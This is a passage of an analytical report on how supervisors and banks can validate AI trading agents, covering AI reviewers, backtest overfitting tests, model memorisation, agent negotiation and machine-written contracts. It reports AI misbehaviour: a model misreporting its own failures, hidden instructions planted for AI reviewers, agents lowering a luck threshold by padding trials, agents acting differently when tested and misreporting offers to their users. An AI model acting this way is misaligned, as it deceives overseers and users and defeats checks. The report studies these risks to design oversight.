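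Reliance on AI may also erode the skills that reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found a growth 28 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. Other things may have changed at the clinics over those months. If the effect is real, a bank that gives its validators an AI assistant should expect them to become worse at working without one, including when the assistant is wrong and they need to rely on their own judgement.

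### AI as the reviewer

The remaining option is to let AI do most of the reviewing. If an AI reviewer screened the same 12,500 strategies and flagged 90 per cent of the 200 dangerous ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, people would have 426 strategies to review in full, which would take 8,520 days. The 100 reviewers could then keep up with two agents instead of one, and would miss 38 dangerous strategies from each agent, about as many as with the good ranking.

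It is uncertain whether AI reviewers are that good. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its own work against the standard it sets for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of that standard in October 2026. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI validator that made this kind of mistake could reject a sound model or approve a bad one.

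The models are improving quickly. In November's results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, though none of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a more serious problem for supervision. Greater ability alone may not fix it. A bank would not let a trader validate his own model, and it should be equally reluctant to let a language model review strategies that the same model wrote.

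Using another company's model for the review may add less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared several hundred models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous strategies and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, then 6.4 per cent of those strategies will get past both, by the same arithmetic as for the two loans in a CDO. If their misses were independent, only 1 per cent would.

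An agent could also manipulate an AI reviewer through the material it submits. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict, some in white text on a white background. People wrote those instructions, but an agent whose goal is to get strategies approved could discover the same trick.

Checking a sample of the strategies the AI approved would reveal few of the dangerous ones. In the example, the AI approves 12,074 strategies, of which 20 are dangerous. If people fully reviewed 300 approved strategies chosen at random, they would most likely find no dangerous ones and learn almost nothing about how many the AI had missed.

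A firm could learn more by planting strategies with known flaws among the real ones. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners check. If a bank plants 100 flawed strategies and the AI reviewer approves 25 of them, the bank knows that the reviewer is much worse than the bank thought. The test also works on human reviewers who approve by habit, and a supervisor could run it without telling the bank which strategies were planted. It only measures how well reviewers find the kinds of flaws that someone thought to plant.

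## Whether tests can tell a sound AI-generated strategy from a lucky one

A trading strategy can be worthless even when it has no flaw that a reviewer could find, because it did well in the past only by luck. AI agents make this more common by trying many strategies. Statisticians know how to correct for the number of tries, but the correction needs records that a firm may not keep, and it rejects many good strategies along with the lucky ones.

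### How luck produces a good backtest

Researchers usually summarise a backtest with its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Both figures are annual here. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16 per cent has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, slightly higher than the American share market's long-run ratio.

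A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over five years of data will differ from zero by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. Such a strategy has only about a one in 80 chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1. But if an agent tests 400 of them, about five will reach 1, and the agent will report the best.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this kind of selection. Their correction uses an approximation for the highest Sharpe ratio that luck alone should produce:

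expected highest Sharpe ratio ≈ s × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

- N is the number of independent trials, none of which has any true skill.
- s is the standard deviation of the measured Sharpe ratios, about 1/√years for worthless strategies.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable stays below 1.28 nine times in ten.
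- γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718.

For ten trials, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and 1.79, so the bracketed term is 1.57. Multiplying by 0.45 gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 for the best of ten worthless strategies.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, ten years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
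| 45 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The agent that found the pump-maker rule tested 400 rules on ten years of company results. Even if all 400 were worthless, the best should have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 by chance.

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) rearrange the formula to calculate how much data a search needs. They conclude that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy, because the best of 45 worthless ones has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1. An agent can try that many in a few hours, whereas a person might take months.

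Under the formula, the expected best result rises slowly with the number of trials. A Sharpe ratio of 3 over five years is therefore very unlikely to be luck, even after a million trials, though it may still come from an error in the data.

Researchers usually guard against luck by holding back some of the data and testing the strategy that did best on the rest. This works if they use the held-back data only once. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues object that the researcher often knows what happened in the held-back years, and that the method ignores how many strategies the researcher tried before choosing one. If an agent checks all 400 rules on the held-back years too, about 20 will pass a test with a 5 per cent error rate even if all of them are worthless.

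### Correcting for the strategies that failed

The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's result with what luck would have produced:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period (usually per day), SR₀ is the expected highest ratio from the formula above, also per period, and T is the number of periods. The skewness of the returns, g₃, is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses, and their kurtosis, g₄, is high when extreme results are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both lower the score of a winning strategy that earns a little most days and occasionally loses a lot, provided the data include one of the bad days.

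The result lies between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

The other common test estimates the probability of backtest overfitting, the chance that the strategy with the best backtest will do worse than the median candidate on new data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues take the returns of every strategy tried and divide the history into, say, 16 blocks. They find the best strategy on eight of the blocks and see how it ranks on the other eight, then repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing the first eight. If the best strategy on the first eight ranks in the bottom half on the others 60 per cent of the time, the probability of overfitting is 0.6, and picking a strategy at random would have worked better.

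A reviewer can't run either test on the winning strategy alone. The first needs the number of trials and the spread of their results, and the second needs the returns of every trial.

### One system, from hint to rejection

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that keeps all of this evidence. It resembles the systems funds use to look for trading signals, but its results are public.

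The system first gives the language model GPT-4.1 a hint about an economic idea, such as momentum (the tendency of rising shares to keep rising). The model then assembles a strategy from a menu of approved parts. It chooses which features of past prices and trading volumes to measure, how to combine them into a score, and how to turn the score into a portfolio. It cannot write its own code, and the menu leaves out anything that would reveal future prices. If the model specifies a part that doesn't exist, the software returns an error and the model tries again.

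Next, the software backtests the strategy on large American shares from 2017 to 2021, net of trading costs. It records every result in a ledger, which the model cannot bypass because there is no other way to run a backtest. Then the model gets another hint. After 100 rounds, 99 of which produced a valid strategy, the ledger held 102 trials, including a few reference strategies.

The best strategy bets against recent price moves, using one measure of how far a share has risen or fallen and another of unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares. A reviewer who saw only this result would have thought the strategy was almost certainly real, because 1.69 is 3.8 standard errors above zero.

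But the luck threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. The strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeded it by 0.48, which, multiplied by √5, is only 1.07 standard errors. That gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the pass mark. Gençay then tested the strategy on the held-back data from 2022 to 2025. Its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7 per cent over the four years, while holding the shares earned 40.8 per cent.

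The result depended on the discarded trials. If the ledger had listed only ten trials with the same spread, the threshold would have been about 0.75 and the strategy would have passed with a score of 0.98.

The probability of overfitting did not help here. It was only 0.01, because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner stayed ahead of them. In another search, on 39 exchange-traded funds, the probability was 0.80, and the winner's Sharpe ratio did fall on later data, from 0.37 to −0.23. Neither test caught a strategy that Gençay had deliberately given the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and a perfect deflated score, because the correction adjusts for luck, and this strategy's results came from using future data.

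Gençay used only price and volume data, and easy profits are harder to find in large American shares than almost anywhere else. A better model with better data might do better. The held-out result is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy could still have some merit, but there is no good evidence that it does.

The correction can also reject good strategies. To pass after 102 trials, a strategy needs a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 over five years. A strategy with a true ratio of 1, which most funds would gladly own, would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. If a researcher had proposed the same strategy on its own, before looking at the data, it would have needed only about 0.74 and would have passed 72 per cent of the time. Supervisors may not mind if funds miss such strategies, but the funds will, and they will be tempted to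 undercount their trials.

### What the model remembers

A language model can't really propose a strategy before looking at the data. Its training text includes accounts of which shares rose, which crashed and which trading rules worked, so its first idea already draws on thousands of tests that other people ran on the same prices and that no ledger counts.

Models retain a lot of market history from their training. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could reproduce closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1 per cent for dates covered by its training, but made very large errors for later dates. *StockBench* (2025) tests models only on recent months because GPT-5, without a search tool, correctly described how Apple's shares had moved in 2021.

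*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had memorized about past share moves. Given no data, the model estimated how shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. For dates after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

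In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much such memory helps in a backtest. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower in the later one. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents saw, 69 to 82 per cent of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

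The comparison of periods is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. Over six months, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so a single agent's ratio could easily halve by chance. The five agents also used the same model in the same market, so their results are not independent. The altered inputs are better evidence, although some of the changes may not have justified a different trade.

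The obvious solution is to test a model only on data from after its training cutoff, but suppliers don't always disclose that date. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of option trading, found no official cutoff date for four of its eight models. Even when the date is known, the data after it may cover only a few months, which is far too short to rule out luck. When a supplier releases a new model, the test period has to start again from the new model's cutoff.

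Hiding company names and dates makes recall harder but does not erase what the model has learned. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) warns that the ordinary calculations in an investment process can be properly backtested while the agents that interpret them still draw on knowledge of later events.

Mistakes in the test data can distort results as much as memory can. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good news about the company's results and bets against it after bad news. Using only the date of the news, the rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade. Using the exact time of publication and trading at the next opening, it lost 0.07 per cent. The difference came mostly from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version traded on before anyone could have read them. A reviewer could miss this error even after reading the whole rule, because it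 was in the timestamps.

### Longer periods, wider markets and real time

Published strategies have mostly done badly when other researchers tested them more broadly. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-tested two well-known agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's creators had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares over about six months. When Li, Kim and colleagues re-ran it on the same months with two versions of GPT-4o, they got 0.40 and 0.93.

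The researchers then extended the test to as much of the period from 2004 to 2024 as the data allowed. They used fixed rules to choose shares from historical lists, which included companies that later left the market, because choosing from today's famous companies would have favoured past winners.

| Sharpe ratio | Buying and holding | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
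| Netflix | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| Shares chosen at random (91 companies) | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Shares with strong recent returns (84 companies) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The agents took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. The result is more convincing because the models' training data probably covered the test years, which should have helped the agents.

Wang's own test used newer models and more careful controls. In 91 runs, six models managed portfolios of large American shares through the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. To separate skill from a rising market, Wang estimated what each run would have earned from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares. The rest of the return was not significantly different from zero in any run. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random share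 from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

The six models were small and medium-sized and could trade only once a week, so the strongest models might do better with more freedom. But chance would affect their results too. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. A firm that shows its reviewers one good run may therefore just have been lucky.

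Live results avoid the problems of memory and leaks. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their company ran for customers. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The median account lost about half its money, and 16 per cent of accounts made a profit. The second group mostly traded with simulated money at live prices. In a sample from August, these agents made money on 41 per cent of completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for human customers of the same exchange.

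These figures are believable because the company had a strong incentive to report better ones. They are weaker evidence about professional funds, because customers chose the agents' settings, the first group paid 2.3 per cent on every trade, and the human traders came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

Most published studies of AI trading agents could not have told a sound strategy from a lucky one. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), Zhang audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which contained a trading test. Half of these 75 ignored trading costs, and only 9 per cent adjusted a result for the number of trials. The median test lasted 12 months. With a year of data, the best of 25 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2. Zhang sells research tools in this field and used language models to read the papers, but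 published the quotation behind each judgement so others can check it.

None of this proves that AI-generated strategies can't work. Funds have no reason to publish the ones that do, and Man Group says its agents have found profitable ideas. But a supervisor has to judge a fund's claims by the evidence in its files, and the public record gives no reason to assume that a strategy is sound because it did well in a backtest.

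### How long live results take

A fund could test a strategy by trading it with a little money, but this can take years. The number of standard errors between a strategy's measured Sharpe ratio and zero is roughly the ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 must therefore run for about four years to have an even chance of measuring at least two standard errors above zero. At a true ratio of 0.6, it must run for 11 years.

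One year of live trading is very weak evidence that a strategy is sound. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 makes money in about 84 per cent of years, and a worthless one does so in 50 per cent.

Selection bias can also return in live trading. If a fund launches 50 worthless strategies with small amounts of money and keeps the best after a year, that strategy should have a live Sharpe ratio of about 2.3. Its record is genuine, but a reviewer has to know about the other 49 to interpret it.

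Strategies that make thousands of small, separate bets are easier to judge because they can have much higher Sharpe ratios. About six weeks of results are enough to judge a high-frequency firm with a ratio of 6. The pump-maker rule makes far fewer bets, so it takes much longer to judge.

### Validating each strategy or the process that makes them

If an agent produces strategies faster than evidence about them can accumulate, a firm could validate the agent's search for strategies instead of each strategy. Reviewers would ask how often the whole process, from first idea to final approval, lets a worthless strategy through.

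One way to measure how often a process approves lucky strategies is to run it 100 times on artificial prices that contain no pattern, so that any strategy it approves must be a mistake. If it approves a strategy in 40 of those runs, the fund should also distrust the strategies it approves on real prices. A process that rejects everything would pass this test, so a second test could plant a weak but genuine pattern in the prices and measure how often the process finds it.

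Live results also accumulate faster for a process than for a single strategy, because reviewers can pool results across strategies. Suppose a fund runs 100 approved strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of only 0.2. A single strategy would need 100 years for its average return to be two standard errors above zero. If the strategies' returns are independent, all 100 together have a Sharpe ratio of 2 and need one year. But if the average correlation between them is just 0.1, the combined ratio is 0.6 and they need 11 years. Pooling therefore works well only if the agent produces many strategies whose returns are nearly uncorrelated.

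Gençay's *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) suggests that it may not, finding that 100 strategies from one search were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. This also makes the luck correction harder to apply. If the 102 trials in the first study were equivalent to seven independent ones, the threshold would fall from 1.21 to about 0.7, and the strategy that later collapsed would have passed. Reviewers therefore need the returns of every trial to see how similar they are, because a simple count can mislead in either direction.

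The same study built the correction into the search, so that the agent could accept a strategy only if it beat the luck threshold for all the trials so far. In 36 of the 37 searches with this rule, the agent reported finding nothing worth certifying. It reported a strategy in all 16 searches without the rule. No group of searches, with or without the rule, produced strategies that did reliably better than zero on held-back data. Stopping each search once the luck threshold exceeded the best result led to the same conclusion after eight or nine trials instead of 100.

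But an agent can lower a threshold that depends on its own trials. The threshold is the bracket in the formula multiplied by the spread of the results. Adding a mediocre strategy raises the bracket slightly but reduces the spread by a larger percentage. Suppose the agent in the first study had added 300 strategies with exactly average results. The bracket would rise by 18 per cent, but the spread would halve, so the threshold would fall from 1.21 to about 0.7 and the agent's best strategy would pass. The agent could learn to do this just by noticing that adding mediocre strategies gets others approved, even if it didn't understand the formula.

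Gençay proposes a minimum value for the spread, or a threshold that can never fall. Both are sensible but have to be in place before the search begins. The ledger and the threshold should be outside the agent's control, for the same reason that a kill switch should be.

Validating the process also has weaknesses. Artificial prices may lack whatever makes real markets difficult. A language model cannot use its memory of real companies on artificial prices, so a clean result does not rule out contamination. Some AI models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A process that is right on average can still approve a strategy that risks a ruinous loss.

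It is probably best to split the work. Reviewers would validate the process for luck, which depends on how the search was run and cannot be seen in a single strategy. They would still check each strategy for things that can be seen in it, such as how much it could lose, whether it uses data that would not have been available at the time, and whether it mostly repeats a bet the fund already has. These checks are much quicker than a full validation, and software can do part of them. A fund that cannot produce its ledger should have to treat its strategies as untested and limit the money behind them.

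### When a changed agent becomes a new model

If an agent changes its own strategy after reviewers have validated it, somebody has to decide whether the old validation still counts.

Evidence from live agents suggests that a new setting can matter as much as a new language model, so the decision to validate again should not depend on which of them has changed. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions, though some models were much less consistent than others. A trivial display setting had a large effect on what the agents bought. They saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they bought the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just off the list. In Wang's experiments, adding one rule about holding cash to the instructions cut an agent's share of money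 in stocks by 30 percentage points.

The fund would do better to measure how much the agent's behaviour has changed. It could replay the same few hundred past situations with the old and new versions and count how many decisions differ. Since an agent can give different answers to identical questions, the fund should first run the old version twice. If 4 per cent of decisions differ between those two runs and 5 per cent differ between the old and new versions, little has changed. The new version is in effect a new model if its decisions differ from the old version's 30 per cent of the time.

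An agent should always be compared with the version that reviewers last validated. Suppose an agent adjusts its strategy every week, and each adjustment changes 5 per cent of its decisions. It would differ little from the previous week's version, but after a year only about 7 per cent of its decisions would be untouched.

Regulators have set rules before for when a changed model needs new tests or approval. European rules on algorithmic trading require firms to test an algorithm again before a substantial update, but leave "substantial" to judgement. A 2014 EU regulation on banks' credit models was more exact. Among other triggers, a bank needed approval for any change that cut the risk-weighted assets within a model's scope by 15 per cent or more. A similar rule for agents could combine the share of decisions that change with the amount of money those decisions affect.

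A strategy that changes substantially becomes a new model with no live record, so one that needs four years of evidence but changes this much every three months will never have enough. Each adjustment is also a new trial, and more trials mean that the version the fund chooses must perform better to be distinguished from a lucky one. The record of the process that produces the strategies can continue through these changes, but only if that process stays the same. A fund that relies on this record therefore has to stop the agent from rewriting its own search instructions, or validate the process again whenever the agent rewrites them.

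## Whether supervisors can read instruments and contracts written by machines

AI agents usually trade shares and other instruments whose terms people wrote and thousands of investors have read. That may change, because agents can already negotiate terms and write contracts, including contracts in computer code that execute automatically. If agents traded instruments that machines had written, supervisors would have to understand those instruments as well as the agents trading them.

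How easily supervisors can read a contract made by an AI agent depends on where its terms come from. An agent that buys a share accepts standard terms, which are no harder to read than before. Two agents that negotiate a contract may agree on different terms for every customer, though they will probably start from a familiar template. An AI that designs a new instrument can produce terms nobody has seen before, and a supervisor may read every word and still be unable to tell what the instrument is worth.

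### What agents agree to in 2026

Agents already routinely accept standard terms, as Robinhood customers' agents do whenever they buy a share. Breeden said in June that shopping agents had mostly recommended products while people still paid, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate payment.

AI agents have begun to negotiate in corporate purchasing. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small supply contracts with thousands of suppliers. In finance, agents mostly help people with paperwork. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes large law firms that work with AI companies on reviewing loan documents for leveraged finance, which is lending to companies that already have a lot of debt.

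AI-designed financial instruments are still mostly a subject for research. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents write their own contracts, in language ranging from formal to ordinary, but only to cooperate in a bargaining task. Programmers also use AI to help write smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. There is no well-known case of a bank selling a security that an AI designed by itself, though a bank would have little reason to publicize one.

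### What happens when agents negotiate

In the most realistic experiment, in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them in an office market. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody approved the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company also ran three other versions, and in two of the four it gave some people a weaker model without telling them.

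For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Supervisors often learn about bad deals from complaints, and customers won't complain about a bad deal they don't notice, even a large one. The sums in this market were small, though, and the participants were colleagues.

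Supervisors who look only at prices can also miss bad behaviour. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in simple games, such as the sale of a used car. When an agent could consult its user, that user's side earned 13.7 per cent more on average. But in 14.3 per cent of games, agents misled or pressured their own users. For example, one agent reported a $52 offer when the other side had offered $48.

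Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. It included bargaining over non-negotiable terms, such as guaranteed future work in return for a lower hourly rate. None of it was correlated with the agents' earnings, so a reviewer who looked only at results would not find it.

One language model played the users and another judged the agents' conduct, so the exact rates may not carry over to real customers. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in the usual safeguard of asking the customer to approve a deal, because approval gives little protection if the agent has misreported the offer.

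Agents are fairly good at routine bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they agreed on a quantity and a price in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. They do worse when the future is uncertain. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out in a simulated world with random events. When events were largely predictable, the agents wrote contracts that benefited both sides. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings did so, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better.

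The agents also left out contingency clauses, which set out what happens if something goes wrong, unless the researchers prompted them to add some. Leaving these clauses out of a financial contract would be a serious fault, because they can have large effects. In 2008, such clauses nearly brought down AIG. A supervisor who reads an agent's contract therefore also has to check for missing clauses.

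Simpler mistakes are easier to prevent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that buying agents sometimes went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and that selling agents sometimes sold below cost. The models they tested are now old, and ordinary software can block a payment that exceeds a budget.

### How a seller can hide bad assets in a public contract

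A buyer may be unable to work out what a contract is worth even if the contract is short, complete and public. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two smaller ones knows the factors, but a buyer with an ordinary computer would need an impossibly long time to find them.

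Nobody sells such a contract, and a sensible buyer would refuse it. Arora and colleagues' main result is more worrying because it concerns products similar to CDOs.

Suppose a bank sells 1,000 derivatives, each based on 100 loans. To keep the arithmetic simple, a good loan has a 50 per cent chance of defaulting and a bad loan always defaults. Each derivative pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default. If all the loans are good, an average of 50 will default, with a standard deviation of 5, so the derivative fails to pay about 0.1 per cent of the time.

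Now suppose that 3 per cent of the loans are bad and only the bank knows which. If the bank puts three bad loans in each derivative, it can expect about two of the 1,000 derivatives to fail. Suppose it instead puts 30 in each of 100 derivatives and none in the rest. Each of those 100, which Arora and colleagues call a "booby trap", has a 45 per cent chance of failing, and the bank can expect about 46 failures in total. The loans are the same in both cases, but the buyers receive much less in the second.

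The trap works because the chance variation in the number of defaults grows only with the square root of the number of loans. In a pool of 10,000 loans, the standard deviation is just 50 defaults, so adding a few hundred bad loans is enough to ruin the derivative.

Buyers can see which loans are in each derivative but not which loans are bad. They can, however, look for suspicious overlap between derivatives. Loans come in classes, such as mortgages from one state to people with similar credit scores, and the same class appears in many derivatives. Suppose there are 2,000 classes, each appearing in 50 derivatives, and 60 of the classes are bad. The trap is a group of 100 derivatives that use those 60 classes far more often than chance would explain.

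A buyer can't check every possible set of 60 classes, because there are more than 10¹¹⁵ of them. A shortcut would work in this small example, because two bad classes would appear together in about 25 derivatives and an ordinary pair in only two or three. But a careful seller with a much larger portfolio can add fewer bad loans to each derivative, until the overlap is too small for any known shortcut to detect. Computer scientists call this search the densest subgraph problem, and they believe no fast method can solve the difficult cases.

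Arora and colleagues calculate how much the bad assets reduce what buyers receive. The table compares this reduction with the loss from owning the assets directly, for N classes of assets, M derivatives and D assets in each derivative. The numbers are for N = 40,000, M = 10,000 and D = 400. They are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

| Product | Buyers can rule out a trap | Buyers cannot rule out a trap |
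|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative that pays all or nothing | N/(M√D) = 0.2 | √(N/M) = 2 |
| Ordinary senior tranche | N/(MD) = 0.01 | √(N/(MD)) = 0.1 |

With an all-or-nothing derivative, a trap leaves buyers worse off than if they had bought the assets. With ordinary tranches, the kind banks mostly sold, a trap makes the loss ten times larger, but still a tenth of the loss from owning the assets. The worst case is a second layer of all-or-nothing derivatives built on the first, where a dishonest bank raises buyers' losses from almost nothing to almost everything.

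Honest sellers suffer too. They have no simple way to prove that they have not planted a trap, so buyers will offer them less.

The result assumes that the seller knows more than the buyers about which assets are bad and sells many derivatives that share the same kinds of assets. It also assumes that the search is infeasible, which nobody has proved, and a better algorithm would reduce the computation needed. The formulas describe very large portfolios. There is no evidence that any bank planted a trap of this kind before 2008, although Arora and colleagues point out that past data might not reveal one. Banks had easier methods. In a 2007 deal called Abacus, Goldman Sachs let a hedge fund that was betting against the deal help choose the assets, and did not tell the investors.

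### A pattern that leaves little room for rigging

The computer scientist David Zuckerman found a way around the problem. In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010), he proposes that sellers follow a prescribed pattern when assigning slots to derivatives. The seller can still put the bad assets in whichever slots it likes. Buyers only have to check that the seller followed the pattern, and they can do this quickly.

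The pattern has to spread every small group of assets across many derivatives. If each asset appears in 50 derivatives, ten assets can appear in at most 500 different ones. A good pattern guarantees that any ten assets will appear in nearly that many, say 480, so few derivatives can contain more than one bad asset. Mathematicians call such a pattern an expander graph.

More generally, suppose each asset appears in d derivatives and every small group of assets appears in at least d − Δ different derivatives per asset. Rearranging the bad assets can then change the value of the tranches by at most 2Δ/d of the total loss those assets could cause. In the example, d is 50 and Δ is 2, so a dishonest seller can gain at most 8 per cent of that loss.

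Randomly shuffling the assets would not give buyers the same guarantee, because the seller could reshuffle until it got a profitable arrangement. An agent that tests 400 trading rules and reports the best one creates a similar problem.

Zuckerman's guarantee holds only if the number of bad asset classes multiplied by d is less than the number of derivatives. With 1,000 derivatives and each class appearing in 50 of them, it covers fewer than 20 bad classes, so it would not have protected buyers from the 60 in the earlier example. It also assumes that defaults are linked only through common causes, such as the state of the economy. And if every loan is bad, buyers will lose their money even if the seller follows the pattern perfectly.

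The result of Arora and colleagues is a reason for supervisors not to rely on inspecting instruments designed by AI. Suppose a bank tells an AI which loans are weak and asks it for the most profitable set of derivatives. The AI could produce a booby trap by trial and error, even if nobody at the bank wanted one and the AI never described it as a trap. The supervisor could not count on its own AI to find the trap, because finding it is hard for any realistic computer.

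Zuckerman's result suggests that supervisors should restrict the design instead. If they allow only forms in which an honest and a dishonest arrangement are worth nearly the same, they only have to check the form. This is similar to permitting only products that supervisors understand, but it works even if they never learn which loans are bad. But the proof covers only one kind of trick in one kind of product. An AI that is free to invent payoffs could use many other tricks, including contracts like the one about unemployment.

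### Terms that a computer can run

Supervisors could also require contracts in a form that a computer can run. In April 2010 the SEC proposed that issuers of asset-backed securities file the rules for dividing the cash as a Python program. Investors would have entered their own assumptions about defaults, early repayments and interest rates, and the program would have calculated what each tranche would receive.

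Before 2008, such a program would have let anyone see how small a loss on the mortgages could wipe out a BBB bond. But issuers objected to the cost and to being liable for errors in the code, and some commenters questioned the choice of Python. The SEC's final rules in 2014 required data on individual loans for several types of security but left out the program, which the SEC said it was still considering.

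The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the standard contracts for privately traded derivatives, created the Common Domain Model to describe each trade, and each event in its life, in the same way for every firm. The model is now open source. For a swap, it can record the amount, the fixed rate and the payment dates, and calculate each payment once the floating rate is known. Banks also use it to turn reporting rules into code, so that they report the same trade in the same way.

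If agents had to write their contracts in this format, an authority could compare and add up thousands of them. It would also notice new kinds of terms, because somebody would have to extend the format to describe them. The authority could ask for an explanation at that point.

AI can help supervisors read contracts written in ordinary language. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a system that compares each clause of an agreement with a standard template and picks out the differences. For contracts that agents negotiate from a template, those differences may be most of what a supervisor needs. The method is much less useful for a new instrument that has no template.

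AI is also good at finding flaws in contract code. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. Together, the models produced working attacks on just over half. They also found two previously unknown flaws in 2,849 recent contracts. Attackers can use the same models, so an issuer has a strong reason to check a contract with them before any money goes in.

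People have missed flaws in smart contracts even when the code was public. In 2016, investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract anyone could read. Within weeks, an attacker used a flaw in the order of the contract's steps to take out about $50 million.

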